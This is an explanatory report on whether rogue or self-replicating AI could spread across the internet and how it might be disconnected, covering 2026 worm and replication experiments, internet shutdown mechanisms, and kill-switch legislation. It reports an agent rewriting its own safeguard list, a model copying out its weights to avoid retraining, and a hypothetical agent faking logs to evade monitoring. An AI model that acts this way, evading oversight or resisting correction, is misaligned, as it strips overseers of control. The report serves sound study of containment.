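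The Toronto experiment in June used a more varied network, with several versions of Linux and Windows as well as smaller connected devices. Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times for seven days. On average it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and installed copies of its agent on 20.4, though only machines with suitable chips also ran the model. Individual exploit attempts succeeded 44% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), but copies working in parallel made up for many of the failures. The worm also read public security notices and exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

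In one run, the worm found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote the list without being told to. It stayed inside the laboratory because the researchers enforced their main restrictions from outside the virtual machines it could control. Safeguards in an agent's own code are therefore a poor way to contain it.

Guan and colleagues had planted at least one flaw on every machine, and nobody was defending the network. They also chose not to make the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate undetected. Defenders could still block its routes by isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords, patching flaws, and segmenting the network so that one break-in does not open all of it.

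Anthropic's October research tested whether replication could work without a data centre. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a working model on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 spread another small model to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 was itself running on a separate, much larger server. The testers had also deliberately left a way into the devices open. None of the smaller downloadable models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

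So only models too big for the devices could manage the whole process. Anthropic expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on this task by around the end of 2026. 24 Chasa also reports that success rates rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when new copies received records of what earlier copies had done. Even then, making one copy could take days, and sending several gigabytes to each new device would create traffic that an internet provider could notice. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a replicator of this kind "would be challenging to shut down".

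All three 2026 projects tested whether AI could spread after researchers had set it up to do so, not whether it would try without instructions. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against a comparison rate of 0.5%. A criminal can instruct a model to spread, so the uncertainty about whether it would try without instructions mainly concerns rogue AI.

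None of the experiments showed copies surviving for months while skilled people tried to remove them, as a "persistent" botnet would have to. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably better at hacking than those tested and might reach harder targets, but they also tend to need more hardware.

### Specialists' doubts about a takeover

Many of the specialists who doubted Amodei's warning pointed to the same obstacles. Misra told CBS News that the internet benefits from its mixture of equipment and that its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Varied equipment is a strong defence against a worm with one fixed method, but a weaker one against agents that can devise a different attack for each machine, as the Toronto worm did. It still slows such agents down, and equipment that carries internet traffic is likely to be better protected than a test network full of planted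 flaws.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, stressed the shortage of advanced chips. Their export is restricted, and he thinks an AI would need human help to obtain many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas expects danger only once criminals have enough dedicated compute for long enough.

AI agents may be able to steal chips that are hard to buy. Guan and colleagues note that the two classes of chip they used have shipped in the millions over four years, many of them to cloud companies, research centres and businesses. Those owners pay a lot for their chips and have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them. Theft could plausibly give agents a modest number of sites with powerful chips, but running a large model on a significant share of the internet's computers seems infeasible.

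Cost is another objection. In Sabin's *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (2026), Dhamani calls a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and expensive, even for AI agents. Lee calls the cost of models and compute a "leash" on attackers. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that people who predict one do not explain how it would become real.

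The hardware calculation supports Lee's point about attackers who pay for their own hardware. Hardware costs are less of a constraint on an attacker that uses captured chips, for which Guan and colleagues put the extra cost of each infection at zero. Notch's complaint about the steps missing from Amodei's essay is fair, but the 2026 experiments fill in some of them.

Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti replies that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making adequate decisions quickly could cause serious disruption. Vardi similarly argues that a disaster need not involve the whole internet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but he told CBS News that they might in theory cut off a region by getting into a power station and shutting it down.

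The doubters are probably right that copies of a leading model will not soon fill the internet. Their objections are much weaker against a few dozen powerful servers directing a botnet the size of Kimwolf. That setup would need perhaps a few hundred chips, and Slammer caused widespread disruption with less than a twentieth as many infected machines as Kimwolf had. Because the servers would need network connections to direct the devices, disconnection is more promising against this setup than against thousands of self-sufficient copies.

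## How the internet could be switched off

If responders knew which servers were directing a botnet, they could disconnect those servers and leave everyone else online. Otherwise, they would have to disconnect more of the internet, up to the whole of it. But nobody can turn the whole internet off from one place, which Misra saw as a defence against an AI takeover.

People would instead have to stop what every connection depends on: the routes between networks, the system that turns names into addresses, and the physical links. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined all three for RAND. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened a catastrophe. He considered only worldwide measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, so he left out local ones such as cutting the power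 to a data centre. He concluded that none of the measures was likely to be reliable.

### How data finds its way

Data travels between numerical addresses, which organisations hold in blocks. An internet provider, a university or a company such as Google runs its own network of routers and addresses, which engineers call an autonomous system. Each network needs a record of which neighbouring network to send data through to reach each block of addresses it does not hold.

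Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share routes to internet addresses. *BGP in 2025* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how it works. A router announces the blocks of addresses it can reach to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares the new route with the ones it already has and, if the new route is better, starts using it and announces it to its own neighbours. A network can also withdraw a route. Its neighbours pass on the withdrawal only if they have no other stored route to the same addresses.

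Suppose a hospital connects to the internet through two providers. If one provider withdraws its route to the hospital, traffic moves to the other. If both withdraw their routes, the hospital becomes unreachable from outside, even though its cables and computers still work. APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) reports that routes take an average of 20 to 45 seconds to settle after a change.

People mostly use names instead of numerical addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) converts one into the other. When someone types www.example.com, their computer usually passes the question to a shared computer called a resolver, which the internet provider often runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it works down the name from the right:

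1. It asks a root server where to find the servers for .com.
2. It asks a .com server where to find the servers for example.com.
3. It asks one of those servers for the address of www.example.com.

The resolver stores each answer and reuses it for some time. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of lookups need a new answer from a root server.

The data also needs a physical path. An internet exchange point is a place where many networks connect and hand traffic directly to each other. The Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* explains that this saves networks from sending local traffic abroad and back over expensive international links. Networks also connect to each other privately. Nearly all traffic between continents goes through submarine cables.

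### The size of the job

Some of the figures in the RAND paper are out of date or too high. Vermeer refers to about 200,000 networks, but The ISP Column (2025), a periodical on internet engineering, found 83,739 in the global routing table on an ordinary day in May 2025. In January 2026, APNIC counted 77,900 in the older of the two address systems in use. Only 11,400 of those carry traffic for other networks.

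The paper's figure for exchange points came from the Internet Society, a non-profit. The Internet Society later changed its counting method, which made its total lower and more accurate (Internet Society, 2025). Finch (2025), in *Internet Society Pulse*, lists three registries whose totals ranged from 1,102 to 1,256 in September 2025. One of them, PeeringDB, has since reached 1,309.

The other figures are broadly correct. IANA's official list, *Root Name Servers*, has 13 root servers and 12 operators. Burdette's *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (2026) gives a slightly higher cable count because companies keep building more.

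| | RAND paper, November 2025 | Registries and later counts |
|---|---|---|
| Root servers | 13, under 12 operators | 13, under 12 operators |
| Networks | about 200,000 | about 78,000 to 84,000 |
| Exchange points | over 1,500, or over 1,000 with at least two networks | about 1,100 to 1,300 |
| Submarine cable systems | over 600 active or planned | 607 active and 102 planned |

The lower totals barely change the argument, because nobody could telephone 78,000 organisations in an emergency either. They do matter for a plan that depends on reaching every exchange point, because there would be a few hundred fewer to reach.

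### Ordering networks to withdraw their routes

A shutdown through BGP would start with the backbone providers, or Tier 1 networks. These companies own equipment in several countries and can reach the whole internet through free, reciprocal agreements with each other. Vermeer expects that if all of them withdrew all their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. Making all of it unreachable would require every other network to withdraw its routes too.

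His estimate is probably too high, because much traffic no longer needs the backbone. A Brazilian internet provider that connects directly to Google or Meta at an exchange point in São Paulo could keep exchanging traffic with them without it. Its customers might lose access to a small company's website in Poland but still be able to watch videos. Such direct connections are common. *Peering Capacity at Public Internet Exchanges* (Hernandez, 2026) shows that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, connects at 352 exchange points, and its competitor Akamai at 248. A withdrawal by the backbone providers would therefore most affect long-distance connections between smaller networks.

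The order would also have to reach nearly all the backbone providers at the same time. No official list of them exists, but public rankings of networks by number of customers identify the likely ones. Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. If only the American ones obeyed, that might isolate the United States while other countries stayed connected to each other.

One withdrawn route takes less than a minute to disappear, but a mass withdrawal might take much longer. The routing table for the older address system alone has about 1,050,000 entries. APNIC warns that a router that receives updates faster than it can process them queues them and may eventually discard some. It can then keep advertising "ghost" routes to places that nobody can reach. A major accidental outage in 2020 lasted longer because a backbone provider failed to act on its neighbours' withdrawals. Monitoring systems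 would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically, so staff would have to turn off those protections first.

Withdrawing routes leaves the equipment undamaged, so operators could in principle restore service by announcing the routes again. But they would have to coordinate the restart without the internet, and many telephone systems now use the internet too. Meanwhile, smaller networks could agree on new routes among themselves. Vermeer considers this a serious weakness, because a capable AI might arrange such routes through systems it already controlled.

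### Stopping the root name servers

The 12 root server operators are publicly known and make a much shorter list of organisations to contact. Nine are American, including NASA, the US Army's research laboratory, the Defense Department's network centre, two universities and the company Verisign, which runs two of the 13 servers. The other three are Netnod in Sweden, RIPE NCC in the Netherlands and the WIDE Project in Japan. Vermeer suggests that going through these operators may be the easier way to shut down the internet, since all are in the United States or allied countries.

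But nearly all the root server operators would have to take part. A resolver that gets no reply from one root server tries another, so the three foreign operators could keep the root server system going if they had enough capacity for the extra traffic. If each of the 12 operators independently had a 90% chance of complying promptly, the chance that all of them would do so is only 28% (0.9^12). By contrast, each backbone provider that complies removes some routes, even if others refuse.

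The operators have also published rules that commit them to answering every valid query from anyone, without filtering or taking political sides. The *FAQ* says they may decline or ignore requests to block particular countries or networks. Agreeing to stop answering the whole world would be a far bigger departure from those rules.

Each of the 13 root servers is an address that many machines share. Make Tech Easier cites an official count of 2,003 working installations in August 2026. The *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) describes installations that use a mixture of operating systems, hardware and name-server software and connect through hundreds of providers. This variety protects the system against a fault or an attack that affects one product, but it offers less protection against an order to shut down, because each operator controls its own installations. Some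 operators manage theirs with automation tools, which would presumably help them carry out a shutdown quickly.

Users would notice little at first, because resolvers can keep answers from the root for up to two days. If the stored records for .com were evenly spread in age, half would expire in the first day and the rest in the second. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day, which is plausible if many resolvers delete their records early. Either way, the shutdown would take effect slowly compared with a fast attack. If the number of compromised computers doubled every six hours, as in the earlier example, it would grow 256-fold in two days.

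Some lookups would still work after that. Network administrators often keep their own copy of the root file, and a provider that loaded one could answer its customers' queries without contacting a root server. Any program that knew the numerical address it needed could also connect without using DNS. Stopping the root would therefore mainly disrupt people, who rarely know the numerical addresses of the sites they use.

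### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Switching off physical connections would be harder to get around, but far more people would have to take part. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world, and almost unanimous international agreement. He considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

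He is more hopeful about the biggest sites, and thinks that shutting down the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He gives no calculation to support this, and "disrupt" could mean anything from a slower connection to none. The effect would also depend on how much traffic could move to other links.

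Hernandez gives a rough ranking of internet exchange points by adding up the capacity that ten large networks, including Google, Amazon and Netflix, have installed at each. The top three are in São Paulo, Frankfurt and Singapore, which carry up to 31, 18 and 20 terabits per second respectively at peak times. Of the top 30, eleven are in the Asia-Pacific region, nine in the United States, five in Europe, four in South America and one in South Africa. The highest-ranked American site, in Chicago, is ninth, so an American order to shut down the largest exchange points would not cover the top eight.

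The RAND paper repeats a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic went through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, which makes the United States look more central to the internet. In *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, Stronge, who leads research at the telecommunications data company TeleGeography, rejects the 70% figure. He thinks it unlikely that even the United States as a whole carried that much at any time in the previous decade. He later told Cardinal News that the country had become less central than ever.

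Closing the biggest exchange points would also leave many others working. If the top 20 closed, Cloudflare would still be connected at 332 others. Those have less capacity, and some would probably become badly congested. Large companies also exchange traffic over private links that bypass public exchange points, especially in North America. Even finding the right building can be difficult, because a single exchange point can occupy many. NL-IX, one of Europe's leading exchange points, is spread over 83 facilities in 12 cities.

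There are fewer cables than networks, and cable owners can turn off the equipment at the landing stations without damaging the cables. Burdette counts 14 working cable systems across the Atlantic, so a handful of governments could probably cut most of the direct traffic between North America and Europe. Some data would then travel through Asia or by satellite. A worldwide cut would be much harder, as TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026) shows 1,893 landings that are active or under construction. Even if all of them were shut down, the connections inside each country and over land borders would still work.

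How long this would take depends mostly on preparation. Staff already on site with instructions could turn off an exchange point's equipment in minutes. No such arrangement exists worldwide, and Vermeer thinks operators would have to restructure much of the internet's infrastructure before anyone could disconnect it quickly.

### Nuclear pulses and AI built to fight AI

Vermeer considered two other last resorts and found neither reliable. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which produces electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. But ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know in advance how many computers would fail. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war, and the damage to power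 grids could hurt people more than the AI. The second is to release specialised AI that either uses up the computing power a rogue AI needs or finds and deletes its copies. He thinks this is relatively more likely to work, partly because defenders could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find hardware where it could. But the idea is still speculative. The defenders' AI might itself escape human control, and limits strict enough to prevent that might make it lose to the rogue AI.

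### How governments have shut down national networks

Governments have repeatedly carried out what look like smaller versions of such a shutdown. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew their routes one after another within about half an hour. Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, saw about 3,500 routes disappear, roughly 90% of the country's total. The staggered timing suggested that officials had contacted the companies in turn. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Service returned on 2 February.

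The Egyptian government succeeded because only a few companies connected Egyptians to the outside world, and all of them had staff and equipment within its reach. This worked even though Egypt is one of the main crossing points for cables between Europe and Asia. TeleGeography's map now shows more than 20 cable systems that land there or will do so, and international traffic continued to pass through the country during the shutdown. Much of Egypt's network still depends on a few places. APNIC reports that a fire at a Cairo telecommunications building in July 2025 killed four people, disrupted internet and telephone services, and led the stock exchange to suspend trading.

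Iran has concentrated control even further. A state telecommunications company and a research institute own the gateways that carry almost all traffic between Iranian and foreign networks. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, the government cut nearly all access to the foreign internet for several days. It blocked traffic at the gateways instead of withdrawing the routes, so most Iranian addresses stayed in the global routing table. Some domestic services kept working on the national network. A stricter shutdown began on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, and lasted for weeks. Traffic fell to almost nothing within hours, but approved users kept some access, and others got online through smuggled satellite terminals despite government jamming.

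These shutdowns were fast and nearly complete, but some connections remained in each case, partly because the governments wanted them. Egypt spared the stock exchange at first, and Iran kept some of its own institutions connected. People trying to contain an AI would also be tempted to make exceptions, and the AI might be able to use any of them.

A country can also disconnect itself without dismantling its internal network. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, sets out the requirements in its *Report on Internet Exchange Point Locations*. To keep its internet working when international cables fail, a country needs root servers, name servers for its own national domain (such as .ir for Iran) and at least one exchange point inside its borders. In March 2026 the report counted three exchange points in Iran and two in Egypt, compared with 42 in Brazil and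 136 in the United States. It found at least one in 163 countries.

Those numbers are only a rough guide to how easily a government could cut a country off, since the number of companies with their own foreign connections matters more. But they help explain why Iran's method would be much harder to use in the United States, where many private networks connect directly to foreign ones. If every government copied Iran and closed its international gateways at once, the internet would split into national networks that each kept running, and AI agents in the same country could still reach each other. To prevent that, every government would also have to shut down its domestic routes and exchange points, including the ones its emergency services used. Any large country that refused would keep a working internet of its own, and its neighbours could reconnect through it.

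## Who could order a disconnection

Private companies own most of the equipment that could isolate an AI system, and they can turn off much of it without asking anyone. Vermeer says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a cut at a single building could be "trivially easy". Disconnection becomes much harder when a government has to force a company that refuses to act or doesn't know that it needs to.

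### What companies can do, and what officials can make them do

A developer can stop a model that runs on its own machines and can close customers' accounts. Cloud providers can suspend customers who break their terms of service, and a data centre operator can switch off a tenant's equipment if the contract allows it. An internet carrier can stop carrying a customer's traffic. An electricity utility has less freedom because it normally has a legal duty to supply its customers.

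Organisations that use AI agents need kill switches too. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. IT Brew points out that if the agent is part of bought software, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should decide to shut it down.

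Officials have few specific powers to force any of these companies to act. In a statement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office promoting his bill on AI shutdowns, a supporter complains that no law guarantees that the leading developers can shut down their own systems. Without such a law, officials would usually have to ask a court to order a company to act.

Courts can act quickly when someone has prepared the case. Microsoft spent months investigating Waledac, an ordinary botnet, before asking a federal court in Virginia for an emergency order. In February 2010 the court granted the order without warning the botnet's operators. The order required Verisign to disable 277 internet domains that the botnet used.

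### A ladder of six responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It lists the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
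|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
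| 4 | Shutdown of the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Carriers, exchange points, data centre operator | Officials must reach many companies without missing a connection, using unsuitable or untested legal powers |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

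The paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent on leased hardware in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

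Nobody can cancel all of the agent's credentials, because it has created new ones through the company's billing account and no complete list exists. The model's developer can't shut it down either, since the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The data centre operator could turn off the machines, but may not notice anything wrong with a tenant that pays its bills. If the operator refused to act, officials would need a court order.

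Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware. In a civilisation-wide emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues also accept that cutting the power would probably fail if the agent could set itself up elsewhere before anyone detected it and issued an order.

A power cut is therefore useful only in a middle range of cases, and only if the earlier responses have failed. The paper gives four possible reasons why they might fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system is acting autonomously. The system might use its own credentials and monitoring against the people trying to stop it. Or officials might not agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would try to arrange all four at once, by deceiving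 or coercing the people in charge. This is plausible, but an AI that could do this might well have copied itself elsewhere too, and then cutting the power at one site would not stop it.

### Why a power cut could be slow or useless

The paper identifies five reasons a power shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate partly because running a model takes far less compute than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

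Backup power is a well-documented problem. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia has had several outages of this kind:

- **July 2024:** 60 data centres using 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at once after equipment failed on a transmission line, according to Quartz (2026).
- **February 2025:** About 40 data centres did the same when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid*.
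- **Summer 2025:** Data centres in Loudoun County ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire, as Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, describes.

An agent could do a lot in several days. Copying a model to a new server took at most an hour in laboratory tests by Air and colleagues. Officials would therefore have to get the generators turned off as well, and an operator willing to do that could turn off the computers instead.

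Disconnecting many sites at once could also harm other electricity users. In July 2024, demand fell so suddenly that the grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres on the same regional grid shed twice as much demand within seconds in 2026.

US electricity law was written for different emergencies. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, which Heatmap notes could take long enough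 for the agent to copy itself.

The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them to keep power flowing. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes an October 2026 order that lets a power distributor direct large customers to switch to their backup supplies. Such an order can take a data centre off the grid, but its computers keep running on backup power.

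Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president willing to stretch the law that far might also order a data centre's power cut and leave the courts to rule afterwards. This makes the paper's conclusion less reliable as a forecast of what officials would do, but doesn't affect its account of what the law clearly allows.

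### The president's power over communications

The US president has wider powers over communications than over electricity. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) allows the president to close radio stations, or place them under government control, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. The president may close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

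The Act's definition of wire communication probably covers fibre-optic lines and internet exchange points, because it includes cables and associated equipment. Most internet traffic travels through these, so the stricter condition would apply to most of the network. Data centres are a less clear case because their main business is computing. The power applies only within US jurisdiction.

A swarm directed by a hostile government could plausibly amount to a threat of war. An AI without state backing fits the wording much less well, and in the first days officials might not know whether a state was involved. They could still use the radio power in any national emergency, but that would mainly affect mobile, wireless and satellite links.

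No president has used section 706 to shut down part of the internet, so no court has decided whether the section allows a shutdown or how one would fit with constitutional protection for speech. Judges often defer to presidents on national security, and a first order might take effect before anyone could challenge it. But a carrier that doubted the order was legal might wait for a court to rule before complying, and the fine under section 706 for a company that disobeys is normally no more than $5,000.

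India has much clearer rules. Its Telecommunications Act of 2023 expressly allows the national and state governments to suspend telecommunications in a public emergency or for public safety. Under rules issued in 2024, the senior civil servant in the national or state home ministry normally signs the order. The order must include reasons and the area it covers, and it can last no more than 15 days. A review committee must examine it within five days. Indian officials therefore know who can sign an order and what carriers must do, while American officials would have to work this out during the attack. But the Indian power applies to communications services, and an AI model on a computer in India could keep running without them.

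### The bills before Congress

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would initially cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to remain able to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down.

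The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. After a hearing, the secretary could fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day.

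The definition excludes incidents during "structured testing". The July agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply, although the victim was a real company outside the test.

The bill would also do little about copies outside the developer's control. An AI getting hold of its own weights counts as an incident, which might let the government act before a copy leaves. But once a copy is running elsewhere, the secretary can give orders only to companies that meet the bill's thresholds. A large cloud provider that sells access to the model might qualify, but a carrier, a utility or a criminal running a server would not. In the Brown paper's example, the mid-sized company would probably earn too little to qualify, and the developer would have no way to carry out an order.

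Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that companies would decide when to use the switch. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

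The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to publish standards and guidance on AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, says the aim is to let businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous agents in their own networks. The standards could help a hospital find an intruding agent, whoever developed it, but the bill would not give anyone the authority to disconnect another organisation.

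| Bill | Who could stop the AI | Reach beyond the developer's control | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer, on its own initiative or on a government order | Only copies run by another company the bill covers | Introduced 23 July, stalled by September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate version) | Developer | No power over other people's hardware | Paul blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
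| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisation whose network contains the agent | Agents inside that organisation's network | Introduced 9 September |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that wider Senate negotiations over AI safety had also stalled by late September. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel in September to consider a kill switch requirement, about two years after he vetoed one.

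Even a reliable kill switch at every American developer would leave gaps. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the short program directing an agent can move to another company's model, including a Chinese one, when it loses access to the first. Colgan and colleagues see a related weakness in current proposals, which focus on who should decide to stop a system and pay too little attention to how to stop it.

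### Orders that cross borders

A worldwide shutdown would require orders from many governments, because each can compel only the companies and people within its own jurisdiction. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets a member country suspend its own international services if it immediately notifies the other members, but does not let it force them to do the same.

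The UN Security Council comes closest to having the power to order a global disconnection. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can require member states to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" in response to a threat to peace. The Charter's founders intended this for sanctions against a hostile country, and the Council has never ordered an internet shutdown. A decision would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Each government would then have to carry it out. A 1945 US law lets the president enforce such a decision on communications with foreign countries, but it doesn't cover traffic within the United States.

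Governments would also have reasons to hesitate to disconnect. A country that stayed online while its rivals disconnected could gain a commercial or military advantage, and a request from the United States might look like an attempt to cripple competitors. To persuade China, American officials would probably have to share evidence about the attack they would normally keep secret. They might have to do so while unsure whether China was responsible, a dilemma that players also faced in RAND's exercise.

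### The danger of political abuse

Governments have often used shutdown powers against their own people. Egypt and Iran cut connections during mass protests. India cut off Kashmir in August 2019, when it removed the region's autonomy, and did not fully restore fast mobile internet for 18 months. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that indefinite suspensions were unlawful, but the government kept restrictions in place by issuing new orders. The rules on who may sign an order and how long it may last did not yet exist in their present form, but a 15-day limit does little if officials can keep renewing the order.

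American critics raised this objection in 2010, when they attacked a Senate cybersecurity bill as an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2011 with an explicit ban on shutting down the internet. Critics can now point to the coal plant orders that Klass and Owen describe as a recent example of a president using emergency powers for purposes well beyond a sudden crisis.

The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower than a power to shut down the internet, but it could also be misused. After an incident, the secretary could order a company to suspend any account the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An official could use that wording against a political opponent. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it allows an appeal to a federal court. But the secretary decides the initial request for reconsideration,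 and a request unanswered after five days counts as refused.

Kennedy's bill avoids giving the government this power by leaving the switch with the companies. But a company may be reluctant to turn off a profitable product, which is one of the failures that Colgan and colleagues expect. Paul worried instead that a broad requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

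The objection is strongest against a standing power to disconnect a whole country, since officials could use it to silence millions of people without identifying a dangerous machine. It is weaker against an order that names particular servers, expires within days and goes to a judge at once. Such an order would have been enough for the agent in the Brown paper's example, if investigators could find the servers.

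## What disconnection would stop and what it would leave running

If officials order a disconnection and the companies obey, the effect depends on what the AI was using the network for and how much of the network still works. A partial cut would shut down the largest exchange points and cables but leave slower routes open. A near-total cut would leave only local networks and a few private and satellite links.

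### What an AI would use the network for

An AI operating at scale would use connections for at least six purposes. Only copying weights has to involve a large amount of data.

| Use | After a partial cut | After a near-total cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching targets | Most attacks still get through, some of them slowly | Only targets on the same local network or a surviving link are within reach |
| Copying weights | Large models may take days or months to send | Copying continues inside a data centre but mostly stops between sites |
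| Coordinating | Short messages still pass | Agents at different sites lose touch |
| Renting hardware | Orders and payments still pass | New rentals stop, but rented machines keep running |
| Moving money | Most payments still pass | Online transfers stop for nearly everyone |
| Influencing people | Text still passes, while video suffers | Online contact stops, but people already recruited can carry on |

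Attacks usually need little data, as the tiny Slammer worm showed. A near-total cut would protect a hospital from agents elsewhere but not from agents already inside its network. The Toronto worm, for example, spread inside a single test network.

Disconnection also does not undo what an agent has already done. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, makes the same point even about cutting the power. If an agent has switched off a pump, somebody still has to turn it back on. Cutting access to a single tool may achieve less, because the agent can try again, use a different tool or find another route.

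Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, worries about an AI that rents its own hardware or uses someone else's without their knowledge. He says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that its developer could not turn it off. A near-total cut would stop such an AI from renting more machines. The machines it already rented would keep running until the provider suspended the account, which might happen when a payment failed.

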